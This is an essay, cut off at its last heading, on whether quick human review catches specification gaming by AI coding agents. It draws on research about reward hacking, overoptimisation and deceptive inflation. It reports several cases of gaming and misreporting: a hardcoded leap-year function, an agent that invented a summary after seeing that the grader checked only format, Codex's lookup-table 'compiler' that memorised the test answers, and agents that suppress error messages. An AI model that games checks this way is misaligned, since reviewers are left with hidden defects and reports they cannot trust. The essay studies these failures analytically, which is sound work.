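# Does Fast Iteration Correct Specification Gaming by AI Agents?

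## The argument that quick review makes loose specifications safe

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes a request in ordinary words and carries out the steps itself. A coding agent reads a project's files, writes or changes code, runs it and reports back. Specification gaming occurs when an agent meets the literal terms of a request, or of the check that follows, without doing what the requester wanted.

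Many people who delegate work to agents write very little down beforehand. They reason that a vague request does no lasting harm if each piece of work is small, quick to inspect and easy to redo, because the person will notice whatever is wrong and the agent will fix it in the next round. This is true of many ordinary flaws. Gaming is harder to correct this way, because the agent shapes its work to pass the very inspection that should catch the problem.

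### The working loop

The loop starts with a short request, such as "add a page where members can change their password". This is a loose specification, meaning a short or incomplete statement of what the person wants, which the person fills in as the work proceeds. The request leaves out how long a password must be and what happens to a member's other open sessions. The agent settles those points and delivers an increment, meaning one piece of work that a reviewer accepts or rejects before making the next request. The reviewer might read every changed line, run the tests, click through the page in a browser, or skim the agent's summary. If the result seems good enough, the reviewer accepts it and the next request builds on it. If not, the reviewer explains what is wrong and the agent tries again.

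In *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that an agent may build and test a new version every few minutes, while the developer examines the product and steers every tens of minutes to hours, and outside users take hours to weeks to respond. When Ng built a typing app for his daughter, the agent could work unattended for around an hour, checking the app in a web browser several times before coming back to him. So by the time a person sees a new version, the agent has often tested it repeatedly against its own checks.

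### A function that passes its tests

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the term its standard definition: behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many of their cases came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. One robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. When the focus is on the reward or score, people often call this behavior reward hacking.

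*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts a trained model's action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the paper's eight settings.

A coding example needs only one line. Suppose someone building a family-history program asks an agent for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the project has three tests: 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The agent delivers this:

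```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

All three tests pass, but the function gives the wrong answer for 1996, 1896 and every other leap year outside the list. The tests are the visible check, which is whatever the agent can see or predict about how someone will judge its work. A demo can also be a visible check, and so can a reviewer's habit of trying only the first two buttons. The function is a gamed deliverable, which means it passes the visible check because the agent shaped it to that check, but fails the real purpose.

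This can happen without any intent to deceive. The agent might describe the list openly in its summary, and a reviewer who reads only the test results would still accept the function. The function then contains a hidden defect, a flaw that remains in the work after acceptance.

### The case for short requests

François Zaninotto, who runs the software company Marmelab, makes one of the strongest cases for iteration in *Spec-Driven Development* (November 2025). He criticizes the practice of having a tool generate requirements, a design and a task list before an agent writes any code. In one of his examples, a developer wanted a time-tracking app to display the current date, and the tool produced eight files and 1,300 lines of text. The documents also didn't ensure that the agent did the work it marked as done. In another example, it ticked off the task "verify implementation" without writing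 a single unit test, and left instructions for manual testing instead.

He finds the riskiest assumption in the product, designs the simplest experiment that would test it, and has the agent build that. If the experiment fails, he designs another; if it works, he moves on to the next assumption. He reports building fairly complex software this way "without ever looking at the code", including a 3D sculpting tool that took about ten hours. His instructions were often short and vague, and some led to dead ends, which he doesn't mind because he loses so little on them.

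Peter Steinberger, a developer who works alone on an application of about 300,000 lines, came to a similar view in *Just Talk To It* (October 2025). For user interface work, he will "woefully under-spec" a request, watch the page change in the browser as the agent builds, and queue up corrections. He also considers how many files a change will touch, which he calls its "blast radius", because several small changes are much easier to undo than a few large ones.

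These habits rest on the claim that developers can't fully know what to build before they start building. Kent Beck, who developed test-driven development and helped write the Agile Manifesto, says in Feedforward's *Unlocking AI Development* (2026) that getting the specification right up front works only if you learn nothing and nothing changes. Releasing software changes what people want from it. Tornhill's *A Blast from the Past* also treats implementation as part of finding out what to build. And judging a result usually takes less effort than describing it in advance, as Krakovna and colleagues grant even while cataloguing the ways agents exploit descriptions.

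This is a good argument. People cannot foresee all their requirements, but they recognize a wrong result when they see it. An agent now produces a result in minutes, so a vague request wastes minutes at worst, and the person can use what they learned in the next request. Someone who writes a long specification puts effort into guesses, and the agent may not follow it anyway.

This testimony comes from practitioners describing their own projects, with no comparison group, which limits how far it generalizes. The examples are also mostly things a person can look at, such as a sculpting tool, a web page and a typing game for a child. When a feature is tricky, Steinberger himself switches to having the agent write a specification, which he gives to a second model for criticism. Beck is also wary. He calls the models genies because with a genie "you get what you asked for, not what you wanted",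 and his *Genie Wants to Leap* describes AI tools that delete tests or fake an implementation when a large restructuring gets stuck.

Marc Brooker argues in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (April 2026) that the critics have misread the method. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and has written about specifications for Kiro, one of the tools Zaninotto criticizes. He agrees that teams almost never know all their requirements at the start. He proposes iterating on the specification itself, a versioned document from which agents derive the code. People refine and extend it in an outer loop and settle conflicts between requirements.

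Both men want iteration, but they differ over what a person should revise and how often that person needs to check the work. This difference affects gaming in two opposing ways. A written specification gives the reviewer something to judge against besides memory and a demo. But the main benefit Brooker claims is that agents with a clear specification can run for long periods with nobody in the tight loop of building and testing, and a longer run leaves more to judge at the end.

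### Building got cheap and judging did not

Markus Eisele, a developer advocate at IBM Research, argues that this view undercounts the work of iteration. In an essay for O'Reilly Radar, the publisher's technology commentary site, he lists what follows an easily written prompt: reviewing output, clarifying intent, asking for changes, rerunning tests, and finding the next gap. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the result matches the real goal, and "that person becomes the oracle", the software testing term for whatever determines whether an output is correct. Unlike an automated test, which checks the same condition every time, a person doing that job gets tired and rushed.

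If building an increment costs *b*, judging it costs *j*, and the work takes *n* rounds, the total cost is *n*(*b* + *j*), plus whatever damage undetected flaws do later. Agents have pushed *b* close to zero, but much of *j* remains. Willison's *Writing code is cheap now* includes knowing that the code works in what good code still costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models verification as limited by human time, so its cost does not fall the way the cost of automation does.

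In *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, Eisele concludes that a loose specification defers cost and makes it harder to see. He draws total cost as a U-shaped curve, high with either no specification or an exhaustive one, and lowest around well-structured acceptance criteria. He bases the curve on reasoning rather than measurement, so it doesn't show where the lowest point lies for any given project. He concedes that people can recover from underspecification when a single agent works on a small, bounded task, which is close to the setting Zaninotto describes.

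Eisele's remedy of moving the oracle into automated tests saves the reviewer's attention, but it also gives the agent a precise, visible check that it could game. The leap-year function passed such a check. Eisele sees this risk and advises asking a second agent, before anyone builds, to look for ways an implementation could pass the written criteria while violating the intent.

### Three kinds of flaw

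Whether review catches a flaw depends partly on how the flaw got there. The family-history program can show all three possibilities.

Sometimes a requirement is missing because nobody thought of it. Before the calendar reform of 1582, every fourth year was a leap year, so an ancestor could have been born on February 29, 1500, a date that does not exist under the modern rule. The request did not mention old calendars, and an agent that implements the modern rule perfectly has made no error. *Being a Long Prompter* (2026), a blog post from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, separates details that people don't care about from those they were too lazy to write down and those they hadn't realized they cared about. The post argues that omissions of the last two kinds are no reason to trust the model less.

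An agent that makes an honest mistake, by contrast, is trying to do the intended task but gets it wrong. Suppose it writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. That function also passes the three tests, but it is wrong for 1900, a year that will come up often in a family-history program.

The gamed deliverable is the function with the two-item list. Its flaw can be easier to find than an honest mistake, because anyone who opened the file would spot the list in seconds but might well accept "divisible by four". Gamed work differs in where its flaws fall relative to the check. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere, including where the reviewer is looking. An agent that games a check builds the work to fit it, so the flaws lie outside the check and passing is very little evidence about the rest of the work.

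Honest mistakes and gaming are hard to tell apart from the outside. A held-out test, which the agent never sees, can show that a function gets 1900 or 1996 wrong, but a count of failed held-out tests mixes the two. One way to separate them is to vary what the agent can see. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave agents the same job with and without the ability to run the scoring tests. Agents that couldn't run the tests left honest gaps, while in many runs agents that could run them got near-perfect scores from a demo that bypassed the requested library. The distinction matters for iteration because a remedy for carelessness, such as asking the agent to double-check, may not fix work that is already tailored to the check.

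### What the argument needs to be true

For quick review to make a loose specification safe, four things have to hold:

1. Flaws show at review.
2. Review happens, with enough care, before the next increment builds on the work.
3. Feedback moves the agent toward the real aim and not merely toward a better appearance.
4. Redoing the work stays cheap when someone finds a flaw late.

The concern that flaws may go unseen has a longer history in AI safety. John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described it in general terms in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He observes that in most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. This process fails when they cannot see what goes wrong. He imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages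 on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop reporting others. The software begins to fail silently, so the dashboard improves even though the customers' experience does not. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the reward favors anything that reduces the number of messages, including hiding errors.

Wentworth describes a separate case where nobody hides anything. Someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to run in a garage, gets a design that works exactly as advertised, and never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power would not show whether it could. Leaded gasoline is a real example of a flaw that was slow to appear. It made engines run more smoothly, and the harm became apparent only after decades of large-scale use.

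His subject is the training of powerful AI systems and the risk of catastrophe, so his conclusion does not fully apply to a password page. He considers the objection that organizations constantly reward people for hiding problems and still survive, and replies that twentieth-century capabilities made it hard to wipe out humanity. That reply seems to concede that ordinary projects can live with some hidden defects. Defects also vary in how visible they are. One increment can contain both an obvious defect, such as a misplaced button, and one that is easy to miss, such as a missing permission check.

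Whether review is careful and timely depends more on people than on agents. Steinberger runs between three and eight agents in parallel and clicks through several changes at once. Ng reports spending much less time hunting for bugs than he did a year earlier, because agents now test their own code. He uses the time to decide on features, which is sensible if the agents' testing is sound. When one agent's output goes straight to another, nobody may review it, and Eisele warns in the O'Reilly essay that the second agent treats the first one's misreading as fact.

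An agent can also resolve a complaint without fixing the underlying error. Suppose the reviewer reports that the leap-year function gets 1996 wrong. The agent can write the calendar rule, or it can add 1996 to the list. Either change resolves the complaint, and a reviewer who rechecks only 1996 cannot tell which one the agent made. Krakovna and colleagues expect that additional feedback can correct attempts to exploit a flawed measure of success. Wentworth fears that organizations will train away the problems they see and end up with problems that are harder to notice. Either outcome is possible with the same reviewer and agent, depending on what the reviewer checks next.

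When reviewers can't see a flaw or don't look carefully enough, being able to redo the work quickly limits the damage. A flaw found a month late does little harm if the agent can still replace the faulty part in minutes. Beck relies on this when he contrasts software with a burnt chicken, which can't be uncooked. But he also says that changing code is harder than writing it in the first place, and that agents add complexity faster than they can handle it. Fixes may therefore become harder as increments accumulate, though how much harder is disputed. Quick fixes also help only with flaws that someone eventually finds. If the agent responds to each complaint about the leap-year function by just adding another year to the list, the function will stay wrong for 1896 until someone complains about that year.

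## What repeated review does correct

People often learn what they want by looking at what they got, and records of real coding work fit this. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,881 episodes of AI-assisted work in code editors at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Of the 8,728 with valid user messages, 43.5% continued past the opening request. In those that continued, a language model labeled 30.1% of first follow-ups as adding a constraint, 19.7% as clarifying a requirement and 17.9% as extending the functionality. If those labels don't overlap, about two-thirds of first follow-ups filled in or enlarged the specification.

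This pattern is consistent with people starting with a loose request and tightening it once they see a result, but it doesn't prove that they work this way. Some may have known the constraint all along and not bothered to type it. The counts also don't show whether the next version met the constraint. In the other 56.5% of episodes, the person may have liked the result, given up, or not checked it carefully.

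For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In about half of all turns, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details. Users who changed the goal midway accounted for only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. So most corrections seem to steer the agent toward a goal the user already had, rather than help the user discover a new one. They do remove a lot of unwanted work. Only about 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and people deleted most of the rest.

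Seeing results can also change the standard by which people judge them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for the way people who grade a language model's outputs adjust their criteria to the outputs in front of them. These adjustments may not all be real discoveries. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that some criteria became less common once participants had read actual outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. For example, a reviewer looking at an attractive family tree may think of new requirements for the tree and forget about the dates.

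Supplying requirements bit by bit can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user opens with incomplete instructions, inspects the agent's workspace, and reveals the remaining requirements through critiques. Agents recovered most of the intended goals and their code got cleaner with revision, but the strongest models completed only about half as many tasks as they otherwise did. The simulated user knows every requirement from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how iteration helps people find out what they want. It does suggest that requirements a person already knows are better written down early.

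### When the request leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model mathematically why reviewing the work again should help. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person must act through a robot and can describe only *J* of the attributes to it, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise its score on this partial description, the proxy. It responds only to the score, so the same mathematics describes an agent exploiting a loose request and one innocently following it.

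Two attributes are enough to see what happens. Suppose the family-history program has a thorough but slow search, and its owner asks an agent to make it faster. The agent can do this by searching fewer collections of records. Give the search a score for speed, *s*, and one for completeness, *c*, neither of which can go below zero. Let the owner's satisfaction be *s* + *c*, and let limited resources keep *s*² + *c*² at or below 100. The request mentions only speed, so the agent moves down this table:

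| Speed | Completeness | Owner's satisfaction | Better thing to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 | speed |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | speed |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | neither |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | completeness |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 | completeness |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | completeness |

Satisfaction rises for a while, then falls below where it started. The program ends up finding nobody, very quickly.

This ending doesn't depend on the numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's work settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little of it and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

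A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Under those conditions, any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers the person's satisfaction below any given level. In the search example, the damage stops at 10 only because completeness can't go below zero.

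### What updating the request can guarantee

Suppose the person reviews the work at regular intervals and each time can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. These reviews alone achieve very little. A wasteful robot could cut completeness from 9.6 to zero while raising speed from 2.8 to 2.9, which counts as progress when measured by the proxy but leaves satisfaction at 2.9. With the worst possible robot, the person's best option is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

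The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. The person then needs a rule for what to ask for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra satisfaction from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2*s*) for speed and 1/(2*c*) for completeness, or about 0.18 and 0.05 at the start, so the owner is right to ask for speed.

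At each review, the person names the *J* most sensitive attributes and values them as if everything else stayed at its current level. This valuation becomes the new proxy, and any efficient move that raises it also raises the person's true satisfaction, as long as the move stays close enough to the current state.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Satisfaction and resource cost must both be smooth functions, the first concave (no increasing returns) and the second convex (no falling marginal costs). The condition behind the second theorem, that going too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable, must hold too.
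- The named attributes must be strictly more sensitive than all the others. Guaranteed progress therefore stops when the top *J* + 1 sensitivities are equal, which in the example happens at 7.07 each.
- The robot must stay inside the neighborhood until the next review. If it moves more slowly than a rate ε and reviews come every δ units of time, a ball of radius εδ around the current state has to fit inside.
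- The robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

The limit on movement is the best argument here for small increments, and it gives some mathematical support to Steinberger's habit of keeping changes small. An owner who reviews the search at a speed of 6 and next at a speed of 8 gains nothing in between, because the agent has passed the best point and satisfaction has fallen back. An owner who waits until speed reaches 9.6 is back at a satisfaction of 12.4. If that owner then asks for completeness and the agent moves the same distance again, the search returns to exactly where it began. An owner who reviews at a speed of 7 finds a satisfaction of 14.14 and can stop.

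Efficiency is harder to take for granted. It fits gaming in which an agent sacrifices something nobody mentioned for a better score. But an honest mistake might break the search for every surname with an apostrophe without making anything faster. The theorem doesn't cover that case, although an owner who notices the breakage can still ask for a repair. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. To guarantee the best possible outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume that the robot also leaves every unnamed attribute exactly as it was.

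All of this assumes that, at every review, the person in the model sees the complete state of the world up to that moment, including everything the request left out, and knows how much each attribute matters. Suppose instead that the owner times the searches but never checks how many relatives they find. The readings run 2.8, 6, 8, 9.6, 10, each better than the last, so the owner sees no reason to change the request. Repeated review then produces the same outcome as no review. The model can tolerate an incomplete request only if the person inspects the full state, and reviewers of real software often see only part of it.

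### Retraining the judge each round

Developers of language models have seen the same rise and fall in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgment, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, while quality by human standards improves for a time and then often gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

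One remedy is to collect fresh judgments on the newly trained model's answers, retrain the reward model with them, and train the language model against the new version. This makes sense because the new answers are unlike those the old reward model learned from, so its scores for them are more likely to be wrong. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names the Claude and Llama models as examples of systems trained this way.

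Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of this repetition. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against the small ones. They ran four rounds, repeated nearly every variant eight times, and scored the language model with both the large and small reward models on 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

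Over the rounds, the small judge's scores came closer to the large one's. In the first round, training the language model too far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. By the fourth, variants that restarted from the same base model each round stayed above zero even at that distance. Most variants stopped improving much after about three rounds, and all still showed slight overoptimization after four. The average scores make the result look somewhat better than it was, because the full distributions of the two judges' scores still diverged late in each round's training.

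The results depended heavily on what the team carried from one round to the next. Keeping every judgment from earlier rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from the base each round was safest. When the team continued from the previous round's model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. This makes the result harder to apply to coding, where each increment usually builds on the last. The experiments also used very small models and a judge far more consistent than any person.

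Iteration can also repair a specification that someone wrote by hand, which is closer to the situation of a person delegating work. For instance, a reward for average traffic speed can lead self-driving cars to block highway on-ramps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from flawed reward functions like this one. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and asks a judge whether the agent or a reference policy behaved better. When the answer contradicts the reward function, the method learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the bad behavior and otherwise changes little. It matched or beat the alternatives with far fewer comparisons on a set of environments known for reward hacking. The judge was again simulated, and it compared complete runs, so a blocked on-ramp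 would count against the agent even though the original reward ignored it.

Retraining the reward model can reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the language model's own answers become the reward model's next training data, so a language model that exploits a blind spot fills the data with examples from it. In one of their simulations, the standard method first approached the best answer and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the judge wanted, and a larger reward model helped substantially. The simulation kept only the 50 most recent samples, while the best variant in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues kept everything, which may account for some of the difference in results.

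Feedback can also contain too little information to correct a problem. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built a model whose better answers came with an unwanted habit. Because the labels recorded which answer was better but not why, retraining curbed the habit only in the fourth and fifth rounds, with some loss of quality. A person reviewing code can say what to change and what to keep. The owner of the search can write "keep it fast, but search every collection", which a choice between two versions could not convey. Such a comment still doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix the cause of the complaint.

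### A judge who can see what is missing

In the cases where iteration worked, the judge could see where the result fell short. Developers looked at the code and objected to it. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees the whole state, and Wolf and colleagues used the large reward model itself as the standard of quality.

With such a judge, frequent review works better than occasional review. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against a fixed reward model and audited some of the answers. An audited answer was scored on its true quality, minus a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by too much. When the team raised the share of audited answers from 2% to 20% and cut the penalty in proportion, so that the expected penalty stayed the same, the trained models won about 4 percentage points more of their comparisons.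 Rare audits with heavy penalties were barely better than no audits.

Without audits, 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score reflected no improvement in true quality. Neither of the two reward models in the experiment could check facts. One rewarded confident detail, and the language models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded the appearance of diligence, and the language models trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both reward models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, but the stronger reward models used to measure true quality scored answers that repeated the mistake 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower.

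## How gamed work comes to pass review

A reviewer who sees only part of an increment still catches many flaws, because many are in the part they see. But reviewers remove only the flaws they can detect, so the defects left in accepted work are mostly ones they are bad at detecting. Gamed work is the most likely to get through, because the agent fitted it to the check.

### What "redo until accepted" selects

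Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at requests for the family-history program. Of these, 600 are good, 300 contain an honest mistake and 100 are gamed. The reviewer accepts 98% of the good attempts, 20% of those with an honest mistake and 80% of the gamed ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| Type of work | Attempts | Accepted | Share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 588 | 81% |
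| Honestly flawed | 300 | 60 | 8% |
| Gamed | 100 | 80 | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 728 | 100% |

Review here reduces defective work from 40% of attempts to 19% of accepted work, but the whole reduction is in honest mistakes. Gamed work rises slightly, from 10% of attempts to 11% of accepted work, and its share of defective work grows from 25% to 57%.

If a type of work makes up a share *p* of attempts and the reviewer accepts a fraction *a* of it, its share of accepted work is *pa*/*A*, where *A* is the overall acceptance rate. Its share therefore grows after review whenever *a* is greater than *A*. Since *A* is 0.728 here, the reviewer would have to reject at least 27.2% of gamed attempts to keep their share from growing.

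If the reviewer sends back every rejected attempt, and each new attempt comes from the same mix as the first, the chance of ending up with gamed work is 0.08 + (0.272 × 0.08) + (0.272² × 0.08) and so on, which adds up to 0.08/0.728, or 11% again. Further rounds guarantee that the reviewer eventually accepts something, but they don't change the share of accepted work that is gamed. In practice, the agent reads the complaint before it tries again, so attempts are not independent, and that share could rise or fall.

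The reviewer sees little sign of this in the work they reject. Of the 272 rejected attempts, 240 contain honest mistakes, 20 are gamed and 12 are good. Gaming therefore makes up only about 8% of the defective work the reviewer catches, compared with 57% of the defective work that passes. A reviewer who judges the agent by the attempts they rejected will think it is a bit careless but basically honest.

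If the reviewer gets better at spotting honest mistakes and accepts only 5% of them instead of 20%, defects fall to 14% of accepted work. That is a clear improvement, but gamed work's share of the remaining defects rises to 84%.

### A reviewer who sees only the log

The example assumes that gamed work passes more often than honest mistakes do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why training can lead an agent to produce work that looks better than it is. It studies RLHF when the person sees only part of what happened, such as a log, and has to guess the rest, whereas the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model inspected the complete state of the world at every review.

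Each run of the agent has a true value to the person and an apparent value, which is what the person expects the run to be worth given the log and their beliefs about whatever the log leaves out. The person chooses between runs by apparent value, so a system that learns from those choices trains the agent to maximize apparent value. The difference between the two values is the overestimation error when the apparent value is higher and the underestimation error when it is lower.

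This gives two ways for training to go wrong, both measured against the agent that would truly be best:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent's work looks better than the best agent's would, and the person overestimates it by more on average.
- Overjustification: the person underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but the work is truly worth less, because the agent gave up something of value to make a good impression.

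Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, because accurate information is normally good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

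The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It states that an agent trained this way must show at least one of the two failures whenever the best-looking behavior differs from the best behavior. Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The trained agent has a higher apparent value than the best agent but a lower true value, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be higher. That requires higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification.

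In the paper's first example, an agent installs two pieces of software, the second of which may fail to install. The agent can add a short instruction to the command to discard any error message. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without this instruction, so hiding errors has no downside for the agent when the installation works. If the installation fails with errors hidden, the log shows nothing, and the person reading it can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it.

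An example with invented values shows how the outcome depends on the person's beliefs. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user discovers it later at a bad moment, and no attempt is worth 0. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, they value the silent log at 0.1 × −5, or −0.5. That is better than −2, so feedback rewards the agent for hiding the error. An honest error message looks better than a silent log only if the person puts the chance above 40%. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, the trained agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

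More suspicion does not fully solve the problem. In a second example, the normal log records only errors, so even a successful installation leaves it empty. A suspicious person concludes from the empty log that the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to switch on detailed logging, which produces pages of output that the person would rather not read. Many people who use coding agents will have seen something similar in long summaries with a check mark beside every step.

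Feedback also can't teach the agent about differences that the evaluator never sees. In the first example, the person responds to a successful installation in the same way whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the agent can't learn whether the person minds, however many responses it gets. Lang and colleagues tried telling the training method exactly what the evaluator could see and believed. This produced the best behavior in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback still lacked the information it needed.

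This theory is about training, and its examples are tiny. But its argument about apparent and true value compares the option that looks best with the one that is best, so it applies equally to a reviewer who picks the best-looking of several finished versions. The theory probably understates the problem for coding agents, because it assumes that the evaluator's view depends only on what happened. A real coding agent also writes the reviewer a message about what it did.

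There is evidence that training against checkable results makes gaming more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding settings than elsewhere. The training rewards came largely from math and coding problems that a program can score. Such scoring checks only part of the work, as a person reading a log does, but in a different way.

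In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete a set of small tasks, including summarizing an article, but the article file was empty. The model looked at the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Anyone who checked only for a summary in the right format would have accepted it.

### Programs that pass every visible test

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results can overstate a program's quality on larger pieces of work. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent got a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that it could run as often as it liked. A second set of tests stayed hidden until the end.

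The visible tests check each feature alone, while the held-out tests combine features as a user would. The held-out tests are fair because the specification says people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

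Over about 2,000 runs, the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests almost regardless of which model they used, but their held-out scores differed widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models, and no model's average gap was zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under three different ways of organizing the search for a solution, with almost identical visible scores. Someone who looked only at the visible results could not have told good programs from bad ones.

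Large programs had the worst gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines, but 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into separate parts.

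The smaller gaps on shorter programs don't show that working in small increments helps, because a 30,000-line program is the same length whether an agent builds it in one go or in 200 accepted steps. A reviewer who tries out each new feature as it arrives checks one feature at a time, much as the visible tests do. The experiment didn't include a human reviewer, so this comparison is an inference from its design.

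The most extreme case came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code (here, C) into instructions a computer can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. When its own "compiler" received a program, it looked the program up in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. Like the leap-year function with the two-item list, it relied on stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

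Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method kept many versions of the program and favored whichever scored highest on the visible tests, so it selected the lookup table over the real compiler, whose flaws lowered its visible score. This is the same selection effect as in the family-history example, except that an automatic rule replaces the reviewer.

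The other case that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail is a database that answers SQL queries. A query can join two tables, group the rows, and keep only the groups that meet some condition. The agent wrote separate code for each of these operations, and the database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests. When a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and grouped the result by a column from the joined table, the grouping code couldn't find the column, because the parts of the program had no shared record of which columns existed. The task had just 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the defect is real, and anyone writing ordinary reports from the database would soon run into it.

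Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, far more of them had features that worked separately but failed together, or went wrong on unusual inputs. The database, which they say explicitly was not deliberate reward hacking, is therefore more typical than the lookup table. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are several versions old. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current ones probably do better on the same tasks.

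### A working demo and an unused library

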